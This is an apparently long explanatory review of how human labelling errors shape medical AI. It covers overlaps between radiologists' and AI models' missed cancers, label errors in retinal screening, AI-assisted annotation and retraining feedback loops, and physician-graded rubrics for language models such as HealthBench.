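The Australian study by Jiang and colleagues seems to show that AI catches most of the cancers that radiologists miss. They tested two models, GMIC and GLAM, on the 729 screening cancers described earlier. Two readers had missed about a quarter of these cancers on a previous mammogram. GMIC found 83.0 percent of the missed cancers and 89.5 percent of the others, while GLAM found 79.8 and 87.3 percent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding GMIC to double reading could catch over 82 percent of the cancers that both readers would otherwise miss.

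That conclusion follows only if the models scored the earlier mammograms, but they appear to have scored the later ones, on which the screening programme found the cancer. GMIC detected about 89 percent of the cancers that specialists could not see on the earlier mammogram even with the pathology report. Detecting that many from the earlier mammogram would be almost impossible.

Radiologists had detected all of these cancers by the later examination, so the study cannot cross-tabulate their misses with the models' misses at that examination. Cancers that readers had overlooked in one screening round were still harder for the models to detect in a later round, when GMIC missed 17.0 percent of them and 10.5 percent of the rest. Size explains only part of this difference, since GMIC found 88 percent of cancers measuring 2 centimetres or less but 83.0 percent of those previously overlooked.

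The models also did worse where experts disagreed about a cancer's location. Two radiologists drew boxes around 856 cancers, including the original 729. GMIC found 95.5 percent of the cancers whose boxes matched almost perfectly and 90.8 percent of those whose boxes matched poorly. GLAM found 93.2 and 87.5 percent, respectively. The radiologists knew that every case contained a cancer, so their boxes show how hard a cancer was to locate but can't show whether they would have missed it.

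A Korean study examined invasive breast cancers that commercial AI software had missed. *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the software missed 14 percent of 1,097 cancers. Radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers the software missed. On review, radiologists judged 62 percent of the software's misses visible enough to act on.

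Whether a third is more than chance would produce depends on how many of the 1,097 cancers the radiologists missed overall. If they missed a third of them, the errors are independent. If they missed a tenth, the overlap is more than three times what chance would produce. Either way, the radiologists caught most of the cancers the software missed, whereas radiologists in Seoul missed 79 percent of the cancers the software missed there.

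### Different cues and different misses

A model can match radiologists' accuracy while relying on other parts of the image. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) tested this by blurring mammograms. Blurring removes fine detail, so any reader who depends on it should do worse. Ten radiologists each read 720 examinations, each at a randomly chosen level of blur. GMIC and another type of network read every examination at all nine levels, from no blur to severe. A statistical model then separated the effect of the blur from the difficulty of the case and the habits of the reader.

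Blurring the images made both radiologists and networks worse at detecting microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer. For soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring hardly affected the radiologists but made the networks less able to tell cancer from other tissue. This difference disappeared when the researchers combined the two kinds of lesion.

Seven radiologists also outlined the most suspicious areas in 120 of the examinations. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring only the area outside the outlines reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. The networks had therefore been using fine detail outside the areas the radiologists found most suspicious. But networks trained on blurred images separated the soft-tissue cancers about as well as those trained on sharp ones, so that detail was not essential.

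Radiologists and networks that use different cues may still miss the same cancers, since a faint tumour may show too little of either cue. Makino and colleagues did not compare which cancers the radiologists and the networks missed, and their test included only 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions.

van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, examined cancers on which the two had disagreed. The software had missed 15 that at least one radiologist flagged, and it had flagged 11 that at least one radiologist missed. The software's misses had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 for the radiologists' misses. When 14 radiologists reread the images, they saw no lesion in 29 percent of readings of the software's misses and 16 percent of readings of the human ones.

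The researchers suggest that radiologists more often overlooked a lesion, while the software more often scored one too low. But 10 of the radiologists' 11 misses came from a single centre. Because the sample was chosen from cases where the radiologists and the software disagreed, it also leaves out cancers that both missed, so it cannot be used to measure how often both fail on the same cases.

Two other studies hint that AI and radiologists differ in the types of cancer they miss. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, lobular cancers, which often look subtle on a mammogram, made up 16 percent of all 95 cancers but 40 percent (6 of 15) of those that at least one first reader missed. In the Seoul study, 8 of the 66 cancers that only the software found were lobular, compared with 1 of the 38 that only the radiologists found. The numbers are small,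 and the Seoul difference in cancer types fell just short of statistical significance.

A Swedish trial shows that AI can help radiologists detect more cancers in practice. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, AI scores determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also helped them detect cancers. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

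If the AI had failed on exactly the cancers that radiologists miss, it would have helped them little. However, the trial tested radiologists working with AI, not AI alone, and the scores may have helped partly by making radiologists look harder at high-risk mammograms. The trial also cannot show which cancers both would have missed, because the groups contained different women.

### Inherited label errors

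None of these studies shows that radiologists' labels caused a model's misses. GMIC and GLAM were first trained on a New York University dataset that uses biopsies to separate malignant from benign findings. Jiang and colleagues then trained them further on 856 biopsy-proven cancers and 856 normal examinations. That second set contained no cancers that a radiologist had mislabeled as benign.

Radiologists could still have influenced these models indirectly. The examinations labeled normal may include a few overlooked cancers that nobody biopsied. Makino and colleagues also started part of each network from weights trained to predict BI-RADS categories, which radiologists use to grade their suspicion of cancer. The networks may have kept some of what they learned from those grades after training on biopsy results.

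Jung and colleagues, Hovda and colleagues, and van Winkel and colleagues do not state what labels the commercial programs learned from, so their results cannot show whether the programs' errors came from those labels or from other causes.

A direct test would train one network on readers' labels and an identical one on pathology labels, then compare how often each repeats the readers' misses. The Stanford prostate study came close. Its models' outlines resembled the radiologists' even when the models were trained on pathology labels, which suggests that how visible the cancers were on the scans mattered more than the labels.

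### Images that carry little information

If some cases are harder than others for both of two readers, they will tend to miss the same cases even when their errors are otherwise unrelated. Suppose half of all cancers are easy and half are hard. A radiologist and a model each miss 10 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the hard ones, and within each half their errors are independent. Both then miss 1 percent of the easy cancers and 25 percent of the hard ones, which averages to 13 percent of all cancers. Each misses 30 percent overall, so if their errors were independent across all cancers, both would miss only 9 percent.

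Independently written programs can fail on the same inputs. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) cite a 1986 experiment with 27 independently written versions of a program. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The paper later applies the same idea to doctors and AI.

Specialists can look back at the screening mammogram that preceded an interval cancer and check whether signs of it were subtle or absent. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had three radiologists review mammograms from 119 Swiss interval cancers mixed with normal ones. The radiologists, who did not know where the cancers were, found an abnormality worth investigating in 37 cases and none in the other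 82. The AI gave a score of 50 or more to 51.4 percent of the first group and 13.4 percent of the second.

The software gave scores of 50 or more to 13.4 percent of women whose cancers radiologists could not see in hindsight, and to the same share of women without breast cancer in the comparison group. On this measure, it did no better than chance on those cancers. Subelack and colleagues nevertheless take the first result as a sign that AI can detect risk where radiologists see nothing.

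*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The reviewers knew where each of the 46 cancers was. The AI marked the right place for 5 of the 8 cancers they considered obvious misses, 5 of the 10 with subtle but significant signs, and only 1 of the 19 with no finding at the cancer site that warranted further tests. The ASCO Post's *AI Enhances Detection of Missed Breast Cancers on Screening Tomosynthesis* describes a separate evaluation in which AI located almost a third of interval cancers.

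Many interval cancers may have been tiny or absent at screening. In Norway, Hovda and colleagues found that interval cancers with low AI scores were more often of the highest grade than those with high scores (39 versus 25 percent). The low-scoring cancers were also more often triple negative (19 versus 7 percent), meaning they lacked the three receptors that doctors commonly test for. The researchers infer that the cancers that both radiologists and AI missed were growing fast.

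Visibility does not fully explain which cancers the AI fails to flag. The AI scored below 50 on 18 of the 37 Swiss cancers that radiologists could see in hindsight, and it failed to mark 3 of the 8 obvious misses in Norway. It may have inherited a blind spot from clinicians in these cases, but the signs may also have been unusually faint, even though specialists noticed them on review.

### Cancers that nobody has found

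Researchers can count a missed cancer only if someone eventually finds it. This affects overlap in both training and testing.

Training a model on selective labels can create a real overlap between its errors and radiologists' errors, even if every biopsy result is correct, because the training data include few of the cancers that radiologists overlook.

When researchers test AI, cancers that are never diagnosed can make the overlap between AI's and clinicians' missed cancers look larger or smaller than it is. If AI flags such a cancer, the researchers record a false alarm instead of a cancer that only AI found, so the overlap looks larger. If AI misses it too, the researchers don't count the shared miss, so the overlap looks smaller.

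The Swedish trial gives an idea of how many cancers might be missing. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Together with the sensitivity figures, these rates imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers gives about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 with AI and 6.7 without. Random assignment should have made the true totals nearly equal, so unless chance explains the gap, more than one cancer per 1,000 women in the group without AI was still undiscovered. If the true total in that group was also 8.0, the sensitivity of double reading would be about 62 percent rather than 74 percent.

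Additional tests also change the count. Most women in the Seoul study had dense breasts, and their follow-up included ultrasound and, when doctors thought it necessary, MRI. These and other examinations revealed many cancers that the radiologists had not seen on the mammogram. In Seoul, 31.9 percent of the cancers were missed by both the software and the radiologists, compared with 8 percent in an earlier multinational study cited by Jung and colleagues. Much of that difference could come from how doctors found the cancers rather than from the software.

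### An audit of paired errors

Amoei and colleagues propose that before a hospital adopts a language model as a second check on clinicians, it measure on its own cases how much the model's errors overlap with the clinicians' errors. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many clinician errors a model could catch. If clinicians get 10 of 100 cases wrong, a model that fails on the same 10 can't catch any of those errors, while an equally accurate model that fails on 10 other cases could in principle catch them all.

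The audit has four steps:

1. A clinician records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer.
2. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information.
3. Evaluators score both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance.
4. They count the cases that both got right, that only the clinician got wrong, that only the model got wrong, and that both got wrong.

The order in which the clinician and the model answer matters because seeing one answer can change the other. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it answered second, but 3 percent when it answered first. They also want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, since a clinician who defers to it may lose the ability to catch its mistakes.

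In a worked example of 1,000 cases by Amoei and colleagues, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0 percent, only the model in 6.0 percent, and both in 1.5 percent. The clinician's total error rate is 9.5 percent and the model's is 7.5 percent. If the two sets of errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 percent of cases (0.095 × 0.075), so the observed overlap is 2.1 times the expected one. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if this ratio is above a limit such as 1.2, which would rule out the Seoul software, whose ratio is 1.7.

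Auditing against a limit that strict requires far more cases than most hospitals could check. If errors were independent, 1,000 cases would include only about seven that both the clinician and the model got wrong, too few to establish that the ratio is below 1.2. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a clinician and model with independent errors would pass only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60 percent of audits with 20,000.

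The ratio can also mislead when an audit pools healthy and diseased patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The clinician and the model each miss 30 percent of the diseased patients and wrongly flag 2 percent of the healthy ones, with independent errors within each group. Each makes 48 errors, so the simple calculation predicts 2.3 shared errors. The correct expected number is 9.4, four times as many, because both make most of their errors on the same 100 patients. Amoei and colleagues recommend breaking the results down by type of case. Separating diseased from healthy patients would prevent this error.

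The audit measures how often errors coincide, but not why. To find the cause, a hospital could ask specialists to review the shared errors, as the Swiss and Norwegian researchers did with interval cancers. If the image shows a sign that both the clinician and the model missed, better labels might help the model find similar signs in future, but if it shows nothing, the patient needs a different test.

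## What happens when the test answers contain the same errors

An audit of paired errors works only if the test answers are right. If the people who set those answers missed the same cancers as the clinician and the model, the audit counts both as correct on those cases. Any test that takes its answers from clinicians' opinions has this weakness, including one that grades a language model against rubrics written by physicians.

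### A test that rewards copying

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, but the clinicians who labeled the test cases missed 20 of them, so the answer key marks only 80 as ill. A perfect model flags all 100, but 20 of those correct answers count as false alarms, and its measured accuracy is 98 percent. A model that has learned to miss the same 20 patients matches the key on every case and scores 100 percent. If its developer then improves it so that it detects some of those 20, its score falls with each one it finds.

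The damage depends on which patients the answer key leaves out. In the table, the second model misses 10 of the patients whose illness is hard to see, and the third misses 20. None of the models flags a patient who is actually healthy.

| Model | True accuracy | Score if the key omits the 20 hard-to-see patients | Average score if the key omits 20 ill patients at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds all 100 ill patients | 100% | 98% | 98.0% |
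| Finds 90 | 99% | 99% | 97.4% |
| Finds 80 | 98% | 100% | 96.8% |

When test answers miss cases at random, every model scores lower but the best one still ranks first, because a model can't predict from the images which cases the answers miss. If the test answers miss the same kinds of cases as the training labels, the ranking reverses, and a developer who chooses the highest-scoring model gets the worst one.

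### Correcting the answers in a retinal screening programme

Errors in the test answers can also make a good model look poor if it does not share them. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in a Chinese programme that screens for diabetic retinopathy. Certified graders had decided whether each photograph showed disease serious enough for a referral. One grader read every image. A second read all the images that the first had called positive but only 15 percent of the negatives, so most negative labels came from a single reading. A more senior grader settled disagreements.

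The algorithm had learned from 71,043 other images. In earlier validation, the original version had a sensitivity of 92.5 percent and a specificity of 98.5 percent. On 736,083 images from the screening programme, a retrained version had a sensitivity of only 79.6 percent and a specificity of only 91.6 percent against the graders' labels.

To find out how much of the drop came from the labels, Wang and colleagues had some of the images on which the graders and the algorithm disagreed graded again. The graders had called 9,339 images positive that the algorithm called negative, and 57,886 images negative that the algorithm called positive. The researchers randomly sampled roughly 10 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second. Two ophthalmologists graded these images without seeing the earlier answers, and a senior ophthalmologist settled their disagreements. The ophthalmologists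 overturned 560 of the 880 sampled positive labels and 140 of the 2,710 sampled negative ones.

Wang and colleagues applied those error rates to all the disagreements and recalculated the algorithm's results. Sensitivity rose from 79.6 to 92.1 percent, and specificity from 91.6 to 92.1 percent. The label errors therefore explained nearly all of the shortfall in sensitivity but very little of the shortfall in specificity.

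By this estimate, only about 8,900 labels, or 1.2 percent, were wrong. They affected sensitivity so much because only 6 percent of the images had a positive label. About 5,900 of the wrong labels were false positives, which made up 13 percent of all positive labels, and the test had counted each one as a case that the algorithm missed.

Many of the graders' mistakes followed a pattern that a model could learn. Of the healthy eyes they marked for referral, 28.5 percent were highly short-sighted, which changes how the retina looks. Of the cases they missed, 41.8 percent had laser spots from earlier treatment.

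The correction introduces its own bias in the algorithm's favor. The ophthalmologists reviewed only cases where the algorithm and graders disagreed, so each label they overturned changed an apparent error by the algorithm into a correct answer. In a smaller check of cases where the two agreed, Wang and colleagues found errors in 2.5 percent of 200 positive labels and 0.1 percent of 1,000 negative ones, and judged these too rare to matter much.

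Applying those two rates to all the agreements would lower the corrected sensitivity to about 90.5 percent. But the 0.1 percent rate is based on a single image in 1,000, and the true rate could easily be 0.4 percent, which would put sensitivity at about 87 percent. Wang and colleagues recommend that screening programmes review about 5 percent of disagreements. To measure the errors that graders and the algorithm share, a programme would also need to review several thousand images that both called healthy.

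### Peak ground truth

A developer who keeps tuning a model to match imperfect labels will eventually teach it the labels' mistakes. *Approaching Peak Ground Truth* (Kofler, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) calls the turning point "peak ground truth", after "peak oil". A model that agrees more closely with the labels also works better in practice until it reaches this peak, after which closer agreement stops helping and can do harm. With the flawed key for 1,000 patients, the peak is at 98 percent agreement, because a model that already finds every ill patient can score higher only by missing some of them.

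A model past the peak can score very well on new cases, because their labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels. This differs from overfitting, in which a model fits its training cases too closely and does worse on new ones.

Kofler and colleagues propose a way to estimate where the peak is. Its lower limit is how well different readers agree with each other, and its upper limit is how well a reader agrees with their own earlier answers. For the five-point retinopathy grades that Guan and colleagues studied, those figures were 55 and 71 percent.

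The estimate can be wrong in either direction. As the earlier example of two readers showed, a perfect model can agree with readers more than they agree with each other. If each reader's errors vary randomly from one reading to the next, the model also agrees with readers more than they agree with themselves. A score above the upper limit therefore doesn't prove that a model has started to fit the readers' mistakes, although Kofler and colleagues treat it as a sign that it has. They acknowledge that shared mistakes have the opposite effect. If every reader overlooks the same 20 patients every time, both limits are 100 percent and the labels look perfect.

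One proposed remedy is to judge models without reference labels, for example by asking experts to rate the model's output. This could help when the model outlines a tumour better than the reference label does, but it would help less when the experts can't see the tumour.

### Cases on which experts disagree

When experts disagree about the answer, a test may fail to separate good readers from bad ones. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this by comparing a radiologist with someone who guesses by tossing a coin. They assume that if three of five radiologists agreed on a film, another radiologist has a 60 percent chance of giving the same answer, compared with 50 percent for the guesser. On 100 such films, the radiologist has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. If nine out of ten experts agree on each film, the radiologist's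 chance of scoring 80 or more rises to 99 percent, while the guesser still averages 50.

The researchers checked this on the 500 chest X-rays in the CheXpert test set. Five radiologists had set the test answers, and three others had read the same X-rays. The researchers also tested several general-purpose AI models, which newer ones have since replaced. The table shows accuracy at spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

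| How the five radiologists voted | Films | Three other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The models trailed the radiologists by 5 to 7 points on the most disputed films and by 26 points on the unanimous ones. In detecting an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 seemed to match the radiologists overall, with an F1 of 0.66 against their 0.68. On the unanimous films it scored 0.35 against their 0.70, though only about six of those films showed an enlarged heart.

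Elangovan and colleagues advise researchers to collect several expert answers per case when even experts score poorly, and to report results separately by how much the experts agreed. Each group's results should include the number of cases, the number of experts and the share of positives. They also advise treating an adjudicator's decision as one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided differently.

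They go further and argue that any classifier, human or machine, will on average score only about 60 percent on such evenly split cases. The averaging described earlier shows why a model can do better. If each radiologist has a 60 percent chance of calling a film positive, a model that always answers "positive" will match the majority of five on 68 percent of such films. Another radiologist will match the majority on only 54 percent, slightly more than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

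Sorting cases by agreement doesn't expose shared errors. Three readers would unanimously call most of the subtle cancers in the earlier example normal. Those cancers would end up in the group whose answers look most certain, and a model would lose points for detecting them.

### Labels that readers make with AI help

Developers can save experts' time by having a model suggest labels for them to check. Some readers will then accept a wrong suggestion that they would not have made themselves. Let *a* be the chance that a reader simply accepts the model's answer, *h* the readers' error rate when they judge for themselves, and *m* the model's error rate on a certain kind of film. The share of new labels that are wrong is then

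*w* = *am* + (1 − *a*)*h*

If the next model learns the more common label for that kind of film, it will get all of these films wrong when *w* is above one half and all of them right when *w* is below. Its answers become the suggestions for the following round, and the calculation repeats.

Suppose the first model is always wrong about one kind of film (*m* = 1), and unaided readers are wrong 20 percent of the time.

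| Chance of accepting the model's answer | Wrong labels, round 1 | Next model | Wrong labels, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | Right | 20% |
| 30% | 44% | Right | 14% |
| 40% | 52% | Wrong | 52% |

At 30 percent acceptance, the readers correct the model, and its suggestions then make their labels better than unaided ones. Above 37.5 percent, the model's error persists indefinitely, although the same readers working alone would have taught it the right answer. The developer can break the cycle by adding older, unaided labels. If new labels made at 40 percent acceptance are mixed with an equal number of unaided ones, only 36 percent of the combined set is wrong, and the next model reads these films correctly.

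Using the same labels as test answers distorts the next test. If the answers come from unaided readers, a model that is wrong on all of these films scores 20 percent on them and a perfect model scores 80 percent. If the answers come from readers who accept 40 percent of the old model's suggestions, the wrong model scores 52 percent and the perfect model scores 48 percent.

An experiment with planted errors gives some idea of how often experts accept wrong suggestions. In *Are fast labeling methods reliable?* (2020), Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues asked ten pathology experts to label animal cells without help. After a two-week break, the experts corrected labels that they believed a computer had produced. For marking dividing cells in dog tumours, the researchers had removed 149 correct marks and added 149 false ones. Each range in the table covers three levels of difficulty.

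| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the falsely marked cells that experts labelled as dividing | 14–26% | 71–84% |
| Share of the dividing cells with deleted marks that experts found | 26–66% | 18–41% |

Under the formula, these figures imply that the experts simply accepted 66 to 78 percent of the false marks and 31 to 40 percent of the deletions. The effect was much weaker when the experts did an easier task, sorting clearly different cells from horses' lungs. They corrected 78 percent of the planted wrong cell types, compared with 86 percent classified correctly without suggestions.

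Yet the suggestions improved the labels overall. The experts' match with the reference labels for dividing cells rose from 0.43 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect. Networks trained on a single expert's labels reached an average accuracy of 90 percent, up from 84. Part of this gain came from the study's design. The suggestions were the reference labels with errors added, so an expert who accepted all of them would have matched most of the reference.

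Marzahl and colleagues also note that they added as many marks as they removed, which may have kept the networks from learning a bias. The planted errors were probably also less harmful than a real model's errors because the researchers chose the cells at random within each level of difficulty, whereas a real model tends to make the same mistake on cells that look alike.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured how a language model's suggestions to labelers affect its later test scores, using crowdworkers and subjective questions rather than clinicians and images. The 410 workers often adopted the model's suggestions. For some labels, the same model's F1 was as much as 0.56 higher when graded against the assisted labels than against unassisted ones.

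### Whether the help made annotators more accurate

*Position* (2026) argues that people construct every reference standard, and it recommends building several for the same problem and comparing the results. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the choice of standard can matter. In that study, 51 Hungarian high-school students judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis. The students had no medical training, so the results may not apply to clinicians. Each student labelled the images once with AI help and once without, at least four weeks apart and in random order. The AI had learned from the public collection that the images came from, and the researchers chose images on which it matched the original labels only 70 percent of the time.

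Measured against those original labels, AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent, a statistically significant gain. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the original labels or the AI's answers. They placed 23 of the 50 images at grade 1 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, where arthritis is doubtful. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, and the main analysis found no significant benefit. The researchers also found no significant benefit when they counted all 23 doubtful knees as healthy, or all of them as arthritic.

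The students had recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, so Baltay and colleagues could work out where the original gain came from. Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy against the original labels by 7.7 points on the 23 doubtful images but by only 2.5 points on the rest. Seeing the AI's answers had mostly moved students towards the collection's labels for knees that the panel could not classify.

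The study does not show that the AI inherited the collection's mistakes. On the 28 images where the panel disagreed with the original label, the AI's answer matched that label 61 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent on the other images. The study also does not show that the panel was right. Before discussion, its members agreed little on the five grades (kappa 0.18), and they graded more severely on average than the original readers. The AI may still have had a small benefit. On the 27 clearer images, its answer led students to correct 61 wrong decisions and to change 40 right ones to wrong ones.

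### Several rounds of retraining

A deployed model can also create its own labels by changing what happens to patients. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers an intensive-care model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. If the doctors believe the prediction and switch to palliative care, the patient may die, and the prediction will look correct in the record. Following up the outcome can't reveal this error, because the patient did die.

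Researchers simulated the feedback loop with records from 31,269 intensive-care patients. Whenever the model raised a false alarm and the simulated doctor trusted it, the patient's label changed from "survived" to "died", and the model then trained on the altered labels. The false-alarm rate started at 20 percent. When the doctor always trusted the model, the rate rose with each update, even though the researchers reset the cut-off every time to hold it at 20 percent. In one type of model, more and more patients fell above the cut-off but stayed in roughly the same order. The AUC therefore barely moved, and a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

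The rise was slower when doctors trusted the model less, and when the model was retrained on all the data instead of only the newest. The best remedy Adam and colleagues tested was to leave every patient the model had flagged out of the new training data. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) similarly suggests removing outcomes that the model's use may have influenced. Adam and colleagues describe their simulation as a worst case because, in it, every false alarm that a doctor trusted led to a death.

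Overall accuracy can improve while such a bias grows. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), an image classifier labelled part of its own future training data over 90 rounds. Its accuracy rose by 1.6 points when it supplied 80 percent of the new labels, because the training set was growing. But it also labelled more and more images "dog", and did so faster than when it supplied only half the labels.

Written reports can degrade as well. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), He, Xiang and colleagues trained language models on real radiology reports, then trained each new generation only on the previous generation's output. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports, and the rate of false reassurance had tripled to 40 percent. Nobody corrected the reports between generations, so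 the loop was much more closed than a hospital's. Mixing in real reports and filtering out poor synthetic ones preserved much of the variety.

### Whether doctors notice that the AI is wrong

Doctors could stop these loops by noticing when patients' outcomes contradict the AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether they do in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

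| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (70% recover with the drug, 20% without): share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Average rating of the drug, from 0 to 100 | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2 (70% recover with or without the drug): share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Average rating of the drug, from 0 to 100 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

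Because the physicians followed the labels in the first experiment, they left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happened without the drug. But they treated many patients in both groups, and about 70 percent of the treated patients in each group recovered, which was evidence that the labels were wrong.

The task was artificial, and Vinas and colleagues recruited the physicians through a survey platform where participants self-reported their profession. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a more reassuring experiment, in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to the AI more. The physicians in that experiment could check the advice against their clinical experience, but nobody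 has experience of an invented disease. Doctors may likewise have no experience to draw on when a model reports a sign that they can't see in the image.

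## Language models taught and graded by physicians

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word of a text. It learns most of its medicine from what people have written, so it can answer medical questions without training on labelled X-rays. Physicians still shape its answers by writing much of that medical text. Developers also hire them to write example answers, rate the model's answers and write grading rubrics.

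### Correct answers and approved answers

The first stage, pretraining, uses a vast amount of text, which can include textbooks, journal articles, case reports and sometimes hospital notes. The loss is the same cross-entropy as for X-rays, with the next word as the label, so the model learns what a writer would probably put next, whether or not it is true. It learns a doctor's first impression from an emergency note, and the biopsy result from a case report written afterward.

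Hospital notes also leave out much of the doctor's thinking. *ER-Reason* (2025), a set of emergency-room tasks for testing language models, includes 72 full explanations that physicians wrote for it because emergency notes rarely contain them.

Developers then train the model on example answers, which it learns to imitate. After that they often use ratings. Physicians see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The usual formula gives each answer a reward *r* and sets

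probability that a physician prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

The developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher rewards. This trains it to give answers that physicians approve of, which are reliably correct only if the physicians can tell which answer is right.

A rubric replaces the overall choice with a list of criteria, such as whether the answer tells the patient to seek emergency care. Developers can use an answer's score on these criteria to test a model or to reward it in training. The score measures correctness only to the extent that the physicians who wrote the criteria knew the right answer.

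Suppose 100 patients have identical symptoms. Sixty percent of physicians would diagnose disease A and 40 percent disease B, but biopsies later show that 70 patients have B and 30 have A.

| What the training rewards | The model's answer | Patients diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating physicians' answers | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 46% |
| Physicians' approval | Always A | 30% |
| Agreement with the biopsy | Always B | 70% |

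The average physician also diagnoses 46 percent of these patients correctly. If physicians prefer answers that match their own diagnosis, A gets the higher reward, and a model that maximises the reward always answers A. This makes the model less accurate than the physicians who graded it. In practice, developers usually limit how far this stage of training can move a model from its earlier behaviour, so the shift would be smaller.

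### Physicians' verdicts in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of health conversations with rubrics from 262 physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of these physicians. In each, a physician read a conversation and a model's response and decided whether the response met one criterion. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one of 34 criteria. Nearly all the cases had two graders, who disagreed on 22.5 percent of them.

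The researchers counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then divided the variance of the verdicts by source:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| The physician (some are more lenient) | 2.4% |
| The criterion (some are easier to meet) | 15.8% |
| Unexplained, varying from case to case | 81.8% |

The unexplained 81.8 percent includes both disagreement between physicians and the difference between responses that both passed and responses that both failed, because the calculation has no separate term for the case. With two graders per case, the variance from disagreement is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. By that estimate, roughly 60 of the 81.8 points come from physicians judging the same response differently, and a little over 20 from real differences between responses.

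Borgohain and Mariathas could explain little of the disagreement. The criterion accounted for 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. No two medical specialties differed significantly, and removing the verdicts of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 points. Weighting physicians differently, which helped with retinopathy grades, would probably help little here.

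Physicians split on 28.0 percent of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2 percent of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4 percent of cases in which the only uncertainty was a question medicine has not settled. Test designers could therefore reduce disagreement by supplying the missing facts, though these categories explain only about 3 percent of the variation.

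Adding graders would help if physicians disagree because of momentary lapses, but not if they hold different views. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot distinguish these causes. Lapses could explain much of the disagreement, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread biopsies with atypia, an ambiguous form of abnormal cell growth, repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

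HealthBench uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to apply the rubrics at scale, and the model's verdicts match physicians' about as well as physicians match each other. Physician disagreement, which Borgohain and Mariathas call a structural ceiling, does limit this match, but the limit is higher than the 77.5 percent rate at which physicians agree with each other. When two physicians disagree, a grader can match only one of them, so a grader that matched every unanimous verdict would agree with individual physicians about 89 percent of the time.

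Small differences near the top of the scale are therefore hard to interpret. If one model meets 90 percent of the criteria and another meets 92, the extra 2 points may come from responses that physicians would disagree about. A larger test would show whether the gap is more than chance, but not whether the better-scoring model gives better advice or just fits the grader's preferences.

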